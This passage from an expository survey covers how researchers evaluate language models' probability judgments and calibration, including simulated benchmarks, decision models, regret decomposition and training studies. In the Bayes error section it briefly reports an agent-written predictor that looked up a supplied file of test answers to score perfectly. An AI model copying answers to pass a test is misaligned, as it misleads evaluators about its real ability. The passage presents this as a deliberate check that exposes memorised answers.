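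Measurement error can look like overreaction. If an evaluator misreads a steady belief of 50% as 60%, the next reading will probably be lower, and the model will appear to have revised its belief. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found overreaction in every model and on every dataset where they could measure it. The first batch of results changed beliefs most and seems to have replaced much of the models' prior beliefs. Another language model estimated these beliefs from the reasoning text, but a second estimate based on the experiments the models chose gave the same result.

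Akke and colleagues also gave the language models a tool that fitted a statistical model to the data and returned predictions with uncertainty estimates. The tool made the language models' choice of experiments somewhat more sensitive to uncertainty but didn't reliably improve the results. Code execution had worked so well in ProteinWorld because the prompt contained every number the program needed.

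## Judging probabilities that the text does not state

A patient's notes or a description of a company rarely include the numbers needed to calculate a probability, so a model has to estimate it. This makes grading harder, because the evaluator usually doesn't know the correct probability either.

### One event has only one outcome

A single outcome doesn't show how likely it was. If a model gives a company a 30% chance of defaulting on its debts within a year and the company defaults, nobody can rerun the year to count how often the company would default.

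The usual solution is to pool forecasts. An evaluator finds 100 companies to which the model gave a 30% chance of default and counts the defaults. Chance typically moves the count up or down by four or five, so 100 companies are too few to tell a true rate of 30% from one of 35%. Pooling can also hide large errors. In the earlier example of two risk groups, a forecast of 50% for everyone was perfectly calibrated, although every forecast was off by 40 percentage points.

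Proper scoring rules penalize such forecasts, but real outcomes don't show how much of the loss a better forecaster could have avoided.

### A world with known probabilities

In ProbabilityBench, Dai and colleagues solve this problem by simulating the cases. A program draws values for a set of factors, and a fixed rule turns those values into an outcome. The model reads a memo that reveals only some of the factors. Because the evaluator knows the program's probabilities, they can calculate the outcome's probability given the memo by summing over the hidden values that fit it.

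In a very small case, a company defaults only if it fails to refinance a loan, which happens with probability 0.3, and the memo doesn't mention the refinancing. Two hidden states fit the memo. One has probability 0.3 and ends in default, and the other has probability 0.7 and doesn't, so the exact probability of default is 0.3. If a model reports 0.5, its KL divergence from the truth is

$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} \approx 0.082 \text{ nats}$$

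The evaluator can compute this error for a single company without needing an outcome. In general, with *z* for a complete state of the world and *x* for the memo,

$$P(\text{default} \mid x) = \frac{\text{total probability of the states } z \text{ that produce } x \text{ and end in default}}{\text{total probability of the states } z \text{ that produce } x}$$

The benchmark's credit-risk world has eight factors, along with the company's sector and the state of the economy. A company defaults if its resources (cash generation, cash buffer and access to refinancing) plus a random adjustment *R* fall short of its obligations (debt service and principal due). *R*, which is never given in the memos, is 0 with probability 76%, +1 or −1 with 9% each, and +3 or −3 with 3% each.

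One published memo describes a healthcare company in a recession, with strong cash flow, poor access to refinancing and moderate debt service. The published rules set its cash generation at 5.5 after adjusting for the recession, its refinancing at 0 and its debt service at 2. The memo omits the cash buffer, which can be 1, 3 or 5, and the principal due, which can be 1, 3 or 6. The company defaults if 5.5 + buffer + *R* is less than 2 + principal. The table gives the chance of default for each hidden combination, with the probability of each buffer and principal in brackets.

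| Principal due | Buffer of 1 (45%) | Buffer of 3 (27%) | Buffer of 5 (28%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (48%) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 (27%) | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 (25%) | 97% | 12% | 3% |

With a principal of 6 and a buffer of 1, for example, the company defaults unless *R* is +3, which gives 97%. Weighting every cell by its probability gives

$$0.25\,(0.45 \times 0.97 + 0.27 \times 0.12 + 0.28 \times 0.03) + 0.27 \times 0.45 \times 0.03 \approx 0.123$$

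which is the probability that Dai and colleagues list for this memo. If the memo had also revealed that the principal was 6, the correct answer would have been 0.48, and if it had revealed a buffer of 1 as well, 0.97. All three answers are right for the same company, because each describes what a reader can infer from a particular memo.

In the peer-review world, the question is whether a conference will accept a paper. Each paper earns points for eight qualities, such as novelty and clarity, with different weights for theoretical, empirical and applied work. The program accepts a paper if its points plus a random adjustment reach 11.5, unless it has a serious technical flaw. A theoretical paper in another published memo earns 12.0 points, so the program rejects it only if the adjustment is below −0.5. The probability of that is 14%, so the paper has an 86% chance of acceptance.

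Each visible factor has its own fixed phrase in the memo, so a careful reader can recover exactly those factors, and the exact probability remains valid for the text. Every memo also includes eight irrelevant details, such as the number of figures in a paper, without any sign that they don't matter. The fixed phrasing makes the memos much more uniform than real reviews or credit reports.

### Bayes error

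Even the best possible predictor will sometimes be wrong if the memo leaves something out. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any predictor can achieve with the available information. In the refinancing example, the best prediction is always "no default", which is wrong 30% of the time, so the Bayes error is 30%. In ProbabilityBench, the Bayes error rises as the memos omit more information.

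| World | All eight factors shown | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 3.4% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Credit risk | 2.6% | 10.8% | 16.7% |

On real data, nobody knows the Bayes error exactly, so an accuracy of 89% could be close to the best possible or leave plenty of room for improvement. A known Bayes error can also expose memorized answers. Dai and colleagues had agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna write programs to predict the outcomes, and deliberately gave some of the agents a file of the test answers. One credit-risk program looked the answers up and got all 500 right, even though the expected accuracy of a perfect predictor without the file was only 97.5%. When scored against the exact probabilities instead of the recorded outcomes, the same predictions had an expected accuracy of 96.1%, because the outcomes the program had copied were partly random.

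### Decision models

Half of the 16 models that Dai and colleagues compared are decision models, which return probabilities without writing any text. The company TypeSafe started this class of product in September 2026 with Jev, whose results on coherence and other tests appear in earlier sections. The company's founder describes decision models in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) as models for fast, structured decisions that software can use directly.

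*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes some information and one or more questions whose possible answers are fixed in advance. Jev can choose among up to 255 options, place something on a scale of 2 to 10 levels, or give the probability that the answer to a question is yes. A bank's software might send a message straight to the most probable department if that probability is above 0.9, and to an employee otherwise.

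A decision model produces no written reasoning to check, so its usefulness depends heavily on how good its probabilities are. TypeSafe says that every answer from Jev comes with calibrated probabilities.

### Results for 16 models

In the main comparison, each model read 25 memos with their outcomes and then estimated probabilities for 900 new cases in each of the benchmark's three worlds, with one factor hidden. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the exact probabilities in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in credit risk and in detecting leaks of confidential information. Both are generative models, which write text, and both used reasoning mode. Decision models were much cheaper and often gave the best estimates at their price.

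Dai and colleagues also varied the number of examples for Jev and GPT-5.6 Luna. In peer review, the extra evidence helped one model and harmed the other:

| Average KL divergence (nats) | No examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.248 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.199 | 0.411 |

The program accepts 24.1% of papers overall, so a forecaster who ignored the memos and reported 24.1% every time would be perfectly calibrated, with a KL divergence of about 0.36 nats. Jev had a lower divergence than this, and so did Luna without examples, but Luna with 50 examples had a higher one.

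The paper doesn't identify the cause. One possibility is that each example shows only whether a submission was accepted, not its probability of acceptance, so a model may infer firm rules from outcomes that were partly luck. Only about 12 of 50 submissions will have been accepted, which isn't much evidence about eight qualities. The cause doesn't apply everywhere, because examples improved both models' estimates in credit risk. Luna's results also varied considerably among the three sets of cases.

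The KL divergence measures how far a model's estimate is from the exact probability, but the paper doesn't report how low it would be for an ideal learner. It would be above zero, because Dai and colleagues invented the rules of these worlds and the models never see them. An expert on real peer review might expect novelty to count for more than it does in the program, and 25 examples wouldn't be enough to correct all such expectations. The benchmark can show that one model's estimates are better than another's in these worlds, but not how well either would predict a real conference's decisions.

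### Calibration errors that arise by chance

Knowing the true probabilities also lets researchers test the measures of calibration themselves. Dai and colleagues did this for multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each listed group as well as overall. A model's forecasts might be calibrated across all papers but too high for theoretical papers and too low for applied ones. Multicalibration by paper type would rule this out.

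The usual estimate of multicalibration error is the largest gap between forecasts and outcomes across all combinations of group and probability range, with larger combinations given more weight. In peer review, there were 53 groups and ten ranges. The true probabilities have no multicalibration error, but their estimated error was positive at every sample size and shrank as the samples grew.

This happens because the estimate is the largest gap found in a search. If we toss 20 fair coins 100 times each, the coin furthest from an even split will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. An evaluator who looked only at that coin would wrongly conclude that it was biased.

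Ordinary calibration error has a milder version of the same problem. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence, its measured ECE will average about 0.037, because the number of correct answers will rarely be exactly 70. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), a test of decision models, therefore estimates how much error to expect by chance. It randomly generates 200 sets of outcomes from the model's own probabilities and averages their ECE. A measured ECE up to about 1.5 times this average could still be due to chance.

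Nearly all the tested models exceeded the expected value on nearly all questions, often several times over. The direction of the error also varied. Jev was underconfident on all the questions in the main calibration test, which covered support tickets and phishing emails, while LAYA, an open model, was mostly overconfident on the questions it got wrong.

One of their tests, like ProbabilityBench, has a known answer. A support ticket's priority depends partly on the customer's tier. When the researchers removed the line that gives the tier, two priority levels fitted the ticket equally well, so a good estimate would split the probability between them. Three open decision models did this, but Jev put an average of 89% on a single level, so its confidence hardly reflected the missing information. Yet Jev was the best model at ranking its own answers by reliability, and it was underconfident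 on most questions. A user looking at those results could easily miss the problem with the tickets.

### Estimating real quantities

Questions based on real data avoid the invented rules, but the evaluator no longer knows the exact probability. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models about 178 averages drawn from a US health survey, the job site Glassdoor, and PitchBook, a database of company finances. One example is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. A program picked the conditions at random, so the exact figures are unlikely to appear in training data, but someone who knows the subject could work towards a reasonable estimate.

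The model answers with a distribution, such as a normal curve with a mean of 92 kg and a standard deviation of 4 kg. The researchers compare the model's best estimate with one based on a few randomly chosen records. If people's weights had a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average of five people would typically be off by about 7 kg, so a model with an error of 7 kg would be about as accurate as weighing five people. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the true average than a small sample did.

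| Data | Beats 5 records | Beats 30 records |
|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor (jobs) | 37% | 9% |
| PitchBook (companies) | 51% | 51% |
| Health survey | 74% | 38% |

Renda and colleagues summarize the models' knowledge as worth about five records. In about 70% of cases, updating o4-mini's estimate with five records gave a result closer to the truth than using the five records alone. The PitchBook figures probably don't fall with larger samples because a few companies raise enormous sums, which makes even an average of 30 companies erratic.

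The models' stated uncertainty was less reliable. If their distributions were calibrated, a quarter of the true values would fall in the lowest quarter of each distribution. For every model family, more than a quarter did, so the estimates were too high on the whole. In calibrated normal distributions, 80% of true values would lie within about 1.3 standard deviations of the estimate. On PitchBook, the range that included 80% of true values was about three standard deviations either side of the estimate, even for the best models. More certain estimates tended to be more accurate on the health questions, but not reliably on the others. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models' errors may differ in size.

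Unlike ProbabilityBench, OpenEstimate can establish whether a model's beliefs about the real world are close to the facts. But each question has a single true value, so evaluators again have to pool many answers to judge the model's uncertainty. A model that is too confident about wages and too cautious about health could therefore look well calibrated overall. The true values are themselves estimates from finite samples. A collection of job adverts may also differ from the labour market as a whole, and a model that estimates American salaries well would then miss the figure in the dataset.

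### Human judgment as the reference

For many everyday inferences, such as whether crops died after a drought, there are no data from which to calculate a probability. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) presents ProbCOPA, a dataset of 210 such inferences. Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each on a scale from 0 to 100. When 30 new people rated 30 of the items, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original averages, so the ratings are a very stable reference.

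Eight models in reasoning mode, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated every item 30 times. They largely agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely, but they rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale. A new group of people had no difficulty matching the original ratings in that range. The models' answers to the same question also varied much less than people's did.

Low variation isn't necessarily a fault. The human ratings come from about 28 people with different experiences of droughts and traffic, while the 30 model ratings come from one model. One person answering the same question 30 times would probably vary less too, and a good forecaster with fixed information should give the same probability every time. But it would be a serious problem for anyone using a model to simulate a survey.

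Avoiding the middle of the scale is more worrying, since it fits the overconfidence that other tests have found. But ProbCOPA can't show that the models were wrong. People disagreed most about the items in the middle, and they never closely agreed that an item was about 50% likely. A median rating of 50 may therefore reflect many different opinions, and nobody has checked any of them against real events.

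Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, trained models to estimate how likely a statement is, given a short text. They noted that language models tend to repeat a few common probabilities, such as 10% and 75%. Their models divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, assign a probability to each bin, and report the weighted average of the bin centres, which allows much finer distinctions. For example, a model that puts 60% on a bin centred at 0.75 and 40% on one centred at 0.85 reports 0.79.

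Because human ratings are scarce and noisy, the researchers added two other kinds of training data. They had four open models estimate probabilities for new texts. Where the estimates differed widely, they used another model to assess the reasoning behind them and give better-argued estimates more weight. They also used pairs of statements, such as two endings to a story, for which they knew only which was more plausible.

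The fully trained model's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human ratings on the main test set, compared with 0.63 and 0.70 for two larger or more general models without such training. An earlier study reported 0.73 for humans on this measure. Training on pairs raised the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense that involves choosing the most plausible ending, from 75.5% to 95.7%. Those pairs included HellaSwag examples, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format.

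A rank correlation also doesn't measure calibration. If a model gives three statements probabilities of 20%, 40% and 80%, halving all three doesn't change the correlation, but at most one of the two sets can be calibrated. Language models produced the labels for some of the other test sets, and agreement with those labels is even weaker evidence because the models may share the same mistakes. The results show that training can bring a model's ordering of everyday possibilities close to people's ordering, but not that statements given 80% are true 80% of the time.

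The answer to the drought question depends on the reference we choose. A simulation could supply an exact probability, but only for crops that die according to the programmer's rules. People's ratings show what English speakers expect to happen. Agricultural records could supply a real frequency, but it would depend on which droughts we counted. Irrigated crops survive droughts that would destroy others, so the frequency could be very different in records from California and the Sahel.

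### Calibration in a new population

The same difficulty affects any claim that a model is calibrated. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, considers two companies that define spam in the same way but receive different mixtures of email. If both send the model the same message, it returns the same probability, which can't be right for both.

For example, suppose that half of company A's email is spam, but only 5% of company B's is. At both companies, a certain phrase appears in 40% of spam and 10% of genuine messages. The expected counts per 1,000 emails at each company are as follows.

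| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam with the phrase | 200 of 500 | 20 of 50 |
| Genuine email with the phrase | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| Chance that an email with the phrase is spam | 80% | 17% |

A model's estimate of 80% for such an email is perfectly calibrated at company A but almost five times too high at company B, even though the model and the message are identical.

If company B knows the rate of spam at both companies, it can correct the report. An 80% probability means odds of 4 to 1. The odds of spam before reading an email are 1 to 1 at company A and 1 to 19 at company B, so company B multiplies the reported odds by 1/19. The result is odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. This works only if spam looks the same at both companies. If company B receives cleverer spam, the 40% no longer holds and the correction will be wrong.

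Deußer and colleagues found large differences of this kind when they tested Jev on 37 public datasets. Its ECE ranged from 0.003 for identifying languages to 0.279 for identifying emotions in short messages. But the emotion labels came from hashtags and are often wrong, which makes any model look overconfident. When a single request covered many labels, most of them rare, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 20.9%, although the correct answer was "yes" only 4.1% of the time. Jev answered each question separately, and nothing in the question indicated that only one or two of the 28 emotions usually apply.

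Even the direction of Jev's error differed between the studies. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets that required a choice among options, but Sharma and colleagues found it underconfident about tickets and phishing. A company that adjusted Jev's probabilities based on only one of these studies could have made them worse.

The safest remedy is to label some of one's own data and adjust the probabilities to fit the labels. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that Jev was right only 44% of the time when it reported a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. Fitting a single number, the temperature, on 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third. For a yes-or-no question, this method divides the log-odds by the temperature, so a temperature of 2 turns 90% into 75% and leaves 50% unchanged. It can correct general overconfidence but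 not a wrong base rate, because that requires moving every probability in the same direction. Molas recommends Platt scaling, which can correct both problems, and suggests using a few hundred labelled examples.

Molas's title goes further than the argument supports. A model can't know which company an email comes from if that information isn't in the request, but the request can include the usual share of spam or some labelled messages. Jev's estimates in peer review improved when it received labelled examples. Differences between populations also don't explain all of Jev's errors. Molas cites a report that Jev gave a fair coin a 92% chance of landing heads, although the prompt included the correct probability.

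People also have to judge probabilities that they haven't been told. The mammogram problem gives the share of women with cancer as 1%, so readers don't have to estimate it. At a clinic for women who have already found a lump, the share would be higher, and a doctor or a model that used the familiar 1% would underestimate the risk for almost every patient with a positive test.

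## From probabilities to decisions, and what training transfers

A doctor who puts a patient's risk of cancer at 9% still has to decide whether to order a biopsy. The decision depends on that probability and on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to do a needless biopsy. A language model might use one general grasp of uncertainty both to estimate probabilities and to make decisions, or it might have learned the two skills separately. Researchers can test this by training a model on one skill and checking whether it also improves at the other.

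### A correct decision can hide a wrong probability

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, then calculate the loss from each kind of mistake.

Suppose a model has to decide whether to issue a hail warning. The loss is 7 for a false alarm, 3 for a miss, and 0 for a correct decision. The true probability of hail is 0.6, but the model reports 0.8.

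| Decision | Expected cost if the probability is 0.6 | Expected cost if it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 | 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 |
| Don't warn | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |

The best decision is not to warn. Anyone who acted on the reported 0.8 would issue a warning and pay 1.0 more on average. This extra cost is the belief loss. With *L* for the expected cost of an action at the true probability,

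$$R_{\text{belief}} = L(\text{action implied by the report}) - L(\text{best action}) = 2.8 - 1.8 = 1.0$$

Now suppose that the model, when asked only for a decision, doesn't warn. The optimization residual compares what it did with what its own report implied:

$$R_{\text{opt}} = L(\text{action taken}) - L(\text{action implied by the report}) = 1.8 - 2.8 = -1.0$$

The two add up to the total regret, which is the extra cost of the action taken compared with the best one. The total regret here is zero, so an evaluator who graded only the decision would miss that the model had overestimated the risk. The model may have used a better estimate for the decision than the one it reported, or it may have chosen correctly by chance, since a random choice between two actions is right half the time.

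A wrong probability doesn't always lead to a worse decision. With these costs, it is better to warn if the probability of hail is above 7/(7 + 3), or 0.7. The error changes the decision because 0.7 lies between the true 0.6 and the reported 0.8. If both mistakes cost 5, the threshold would be 0.5, warning would be the better choice at either probability, and the belief loss would be zero. Sun and colleagues therefore use nine pairs of costs that add up to 10, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

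The belief loss averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1 is 5(*q* − *p*)² for a true probability *p* and a report *q*, which is five times the avoidable part of the Brier score. In the example, this average is 0.2. To make the nine cost pairs comparable, Sun and colleagues divide each loss by the cost of the worse mistake, which turns the 1.0 above into about 0.14. All their figures below are on this scale.

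### Estimating a risk from past cases

Measuring regret requires the true probability, so Sun and colleagues generate problems for which it is known. The model sees a table of past cases, each with a yes-or-no outcome and up to five yes-or-no features. The chance of a positive outcome depends only on how many features are present. The table has 50 cases for each possible number of features present, and the share of positive outcomes in each group exactly matches the true probability. A problem with five features therefore has 300 rows. The model then judges a new case.

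With one feature or none, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had zero regret at all nine thresholds. So did Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. Harder problems separated the models and settings more clearly:

| Model and reasoning | Features | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimization residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 3 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 5 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
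| GPT-5.5, none | 3 | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 5 | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 5 | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, none | 5 | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

As in the hail example, Gemini 3.5 Flash made better decisions than its reported probabilities implied. Turning reasoning off for GPT-5.5 barely changed its belief loss but made its decisions much worse.

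A follow-up test helps explain why. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 only its own reported probability and the costs, without the table of cases. With medium reasoning, it always chose the action the probability implied. Without reasoning, it did so only 87.7% of the time, so it had trouble even comparing two expected costs. When the questions came in separate conversations, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning still chose the implied action 98.4% of the time. The few mismatches probably arose because it estimated the probability slightly differently each time.

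Small shifts of this kind are common. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rate their confidence in the same answers again, using reworded prompts with the same meaning. The reported confidence moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. If a system had accepted only answers with confidence above 0.8, these shifts would have reversed 4% to 9% of its decisions.

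A more basic problem is that Qwen's decisions often didn't fit any single probability. A model that acts on one probability should choose the positive label at every threshold below it and the negative label at every threshold above it. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning always followed this pattern, but Qwen without reasoning followed it in only 44.5% of the five-feature problems.

### A hidden assumption in the five-feature problems

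Much of the growth in belief loss with more features may come from the answer key rather than from a limit on the models' ability to learn from data. The key depends only on the number of features present, but the models aren't told this in the prompt. Five features can combine in 32 ways, ten of which have exactly three features present. These ten share 50 rows, about five each. Suppose 30 of the 50 rows have positive outcomes, so the correct answer in the key is 0.6. A model that uses only the rows identical to the new case might find four positive outcomes out of five and report 0.8.

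Sun and colleagues checked for this by scoring the same answers against the frequency among identical rows. The total regret of GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning at five features fell from 0.021 to zero. The model had apparently calculated a frequency correctly from the rows that seemed most relevant. That isn't ideal, because five cases are very few and a good statistician would also take some account of similar ones. But the original regret is only weak evidence that GPT-5.5 forms poor beliefs when the data become complicated. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 3.6 did worse when scored this way, so their errors need another explanation.

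### Rewarding the probability or the decision

Sun and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, separately on three tasks. The model attempted each question several times, and training made the attempts that earned higher rewards more likely.

The first was the five-feature problem. In the second, the model read a description of seven weather conditions and judged the risk of serious hail. The true probabilities came from HailFinder, a Bayesian network that experts built to forecast severe weather. In the third, the model read clinical notes on simulated patients and judged whether each had pneumonia or a cold.

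The training had four versions. One rewarded accurate probabilities, and another rewarded decisions with low regret. A mixed version applied each reward to half the examples. In the sequential version, the model stated a probability, earned a reward for its accuracy, and then earned another for choosing the action that this probability implied, even if the probability was wrong.

The researchers tested decisions in two formats. The model either decided in a separate conversation or first stated a probability and then decided in the same conversation. The table shows changes from the untrained model, and more negative numbers are better.

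| Task | Reward | Belief loss | Regret, separate conversations | Regret, probability stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five features | Probabilities | −0.045 | −0.031 | −0.046 |
| Five features | Decisions | −0.013 | −0.015 | −0.010 |
| Five features | Mixed | −0.048 | −0.042 | −0.042 |
| Five features | Sequential | −0.046 | −0.041 | −0.046 |
| Weather | Probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
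| Weather | Decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Weather | Mixed | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Weather | Sequential | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |
| Clinical notes | Probabilities | −0.079 | −0.025 | −0.037 |
| Clinical notes | Decisions | −0.035 | −0.180 | −0.073 |
| Clinical notes | Mixed | −0.069 | −0.153 | −0.089 |
| Clinical notes | Sequential | −0.076 | −0.042 | −0.114 |

The weather results are the most striking. Rewarding probabilities made the model's estimates much better but hardly improved its decisions in separate conversations. The decision prompt allowed brief reasoning, so the model could have estimated the risk of hail first, but it evidently didn't make good use of its new skill. When it wrote down the probability before deciding, its decisions improved almost as much as its estimates. A person who learned to forecast hail would presumably use that knowledge when deciding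 on a warning, without having to state a number first.

Training on decisions had the opposite effect. The model made far better decisions but reported only slightly better probabilities, and most of the improvement in its decisions disappeared when it had to state a probability first. Some of this is expected, because even the untrained model decided better when it stated a probability first, which left less room for improvement. But plenty of room remained, since the model trained on probabilities reduced its regret by 0.111 in that format. The model trained on decisions probably followed its own poor estimate when it would otherwise have chosen better.

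Sun and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a shortcut that doesn't use the probability. It might, for example, have learned how often to warn from the costs and the general frequency of hail, while making little use of the weather described. A similar shortcut could improve the reported probabilities, because a model that badly overestimates hail can reduce its errors just by reporting lower numbers. Comparing the trained models with such simple rules would show how much the models had learned about individual cases.

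The gains did extend to new costs. Sun and colleagues trained the model on the five-feature task with only four of the thresholds and tested it on the other five. The methods that had worked did about as well there. In the clinical task, they added a third option, deferring the decision. The model trained on ordinary decisions reduced its regret by 0.123 on these problems in separate conversations. So it hadn't just memorized the right answer for each pair of costs, though a rule based on overall frequencies could also adapt to new costs.

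Mixed training was the only method that gave large gains in both formats on the weather and clinical tasks. Sequential training taught the model to act on a number already in its context, which barely helped on the weather task when the number was missing.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and found a broadly similar pattern. In one case, rewarding probabilities in the weather task made separate decisions worse, raising regret by 0.228. The size of that increase is doubtful, because belief loss fell by 0.466 in one format and only 0.053 in the other, although both use the same probability question. The harm may well be real, though, since regret also rose slightly when the model stated its probability first.

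### Learning from guesses, programs and a model's own record

Three other studies train models on different tasks and test them further from the training material.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a simulated travel assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. It then learns which flight the user wanted. The assistant isn't told the user's preferences, which are one of 624 possible sets. An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with all the sets equally likely and rules out those that don't fit the user's choices. For example, if the flights differ only in price and the user picks the cheapest, it rules out every set that favors expensive flights.

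The researchers trained one copy of each model on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations and another on the flights the users actually wanted, calling the second method oracle teaching. The Bayesian assistant is often wrong in early rounds, when it knows little about the user. But its guesses may be better training data because they follow from the available evidence, whereas nobody could work out the correct answer in the first round from what the model has seen.

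*Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) covers many more situations. Its full dataset has 14,912 scenarios about sport, healthcare and other subjects. A strong language model writes each scenario and translates it into a probabilistic program, which is code that specifies the possible hidden facts and how they produce the observed results. Running the program gives a posterior for each question.

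In one scenario, teams of five watchmakers compete to assemble watches, and Felix loses all three rounds, each with different teammates. The task is to estimate his dexterity rank among 100 random watchmakers, where 100 is the best. The program's average answer is 34. The losses only weakly suggest that he is below average, because his teammates or his tired eyes could also explain them. Training uses the whole posterior, so if the program gives 34 a probability of 3%, the model learns to give "34" a next-token probability of about 3%.

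Yax and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, train ten small open models to predict whether they will answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The training target is the probability that the original model gives to the correct option. After training, the researchers read the prediction from the model's internal state instead of asking the model for a number. The questions cover science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers test on topics absent from the training set, such as ophthalmology for models trained on other branches of medicine.

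### How far the gains extend

Qiu and colleagues tested their models on flights, then on hotels with different features, and then on web shopping with real product descriptions. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds for two of their three models. Guessing would score about 33%, and the ideal assistant scores 81% on flights.

| Task | Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
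|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

This is substantial transfer. The trained models also described users' preferences more accurately when asked, for instance, to rate from 1 to 5 how the user feels about price. Training on recommendations alone improved these stated beliefs, whereas training on decisions hardly did in Sun and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that recommending well from changing sets of flights requires some idea of each preference, while a model can make many good decisions about hail warnings without an accurate probability for each case.

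Results with 500 human users were more mixed. The untrained models did well from the first round because their default predictions matched most people's preference for cheap flights. Only the trained models improved when given more of a user's choices. But they had learned from users who were as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones, and only some of the trained models ended up outperforming the untrained ones.

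Zhang and colleagues tested their models on scenarios with unfamiliar patterns of results and compared the answers with human judgments about sport. Llama 3 8B's answers went from explaining 51% of the variance in those judgments to explaining 78%, about as much as a set of probabilistic programs did. Average error on OpenEstimate, the test of real quantities such as salaries, fell from 29.0 to 23.3.

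They also tested Llama on the flight problems, which give the clearest sign that transfer is limited. Training on programs raised its accuracy only from 37.8% to 39.3%, although the task, much like judging Felix's dexterity, requires inferring hidden traits from a few results. Training on flight problems raised a similar Llama model's accuracy from 38% to 75%, so a model of this size can learn the task.

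Some of what a model learns from the programs may also be convention. Felix's rank depends on how much tired eyes affect a round in the program, which the story doesn't specify. Gemini 3.1 Pro had larger errors on these scenarios than the untrained Llama, although it is a far more capable model. A mismatch between its assumptions and the programs' seems a more likely cause than a poorer understanding of the contests.

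### Better judgment or lower confidence

The most impressive result of training on programs was better calibration on ordinary multiple-choice questions, which the training did not include. Calibration error fell sharply on the five benchmarks below, although accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 percentage points (from 60.0% to 61.2% on MMLU). The last two columns show the error after temperature scaling, the single-number adjustment of confidence that Islam applied to Jev.

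| Benchmark | Original Llama 3 8B | Trained on programs | Original, rescaled | Trained, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.281 | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.462 | 0.275 | 0.245 | 0.223 |
| HellaSwag | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.158 | 0.058 | 0.062 | 0.051 |
| Winogrande | 0.289 | 0.094 | 0.126 | 0.080 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their models have "more deeply internalized uncertainty" than rescaling would achieve. The table supports this only in part. Rescaling the original model reduced the error more than training did on three of the five benchmarks, so much of the improvement from training may be a general drop in confidence. But after both models were rescaled, the trained one was better on four benchmarks, which suggests that training does more than lower confidence overall. The first comparison is also somewhat unfair to training,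 because temperature scaling fits the temperature separately to each benchmark, while the trained model was not adjusted in this way.

The flight problems show how far lower confidence alone can go. Calibration error there fell from 0.467 to 0.218 while accuracy barely changed.

Yax and colleagues looked more closely at what trained confidence measures. They distinguish a model's accuracy on a question from its output consistency, which is how strongly it favours one option, right or wrong. For a question with *M* options,

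$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

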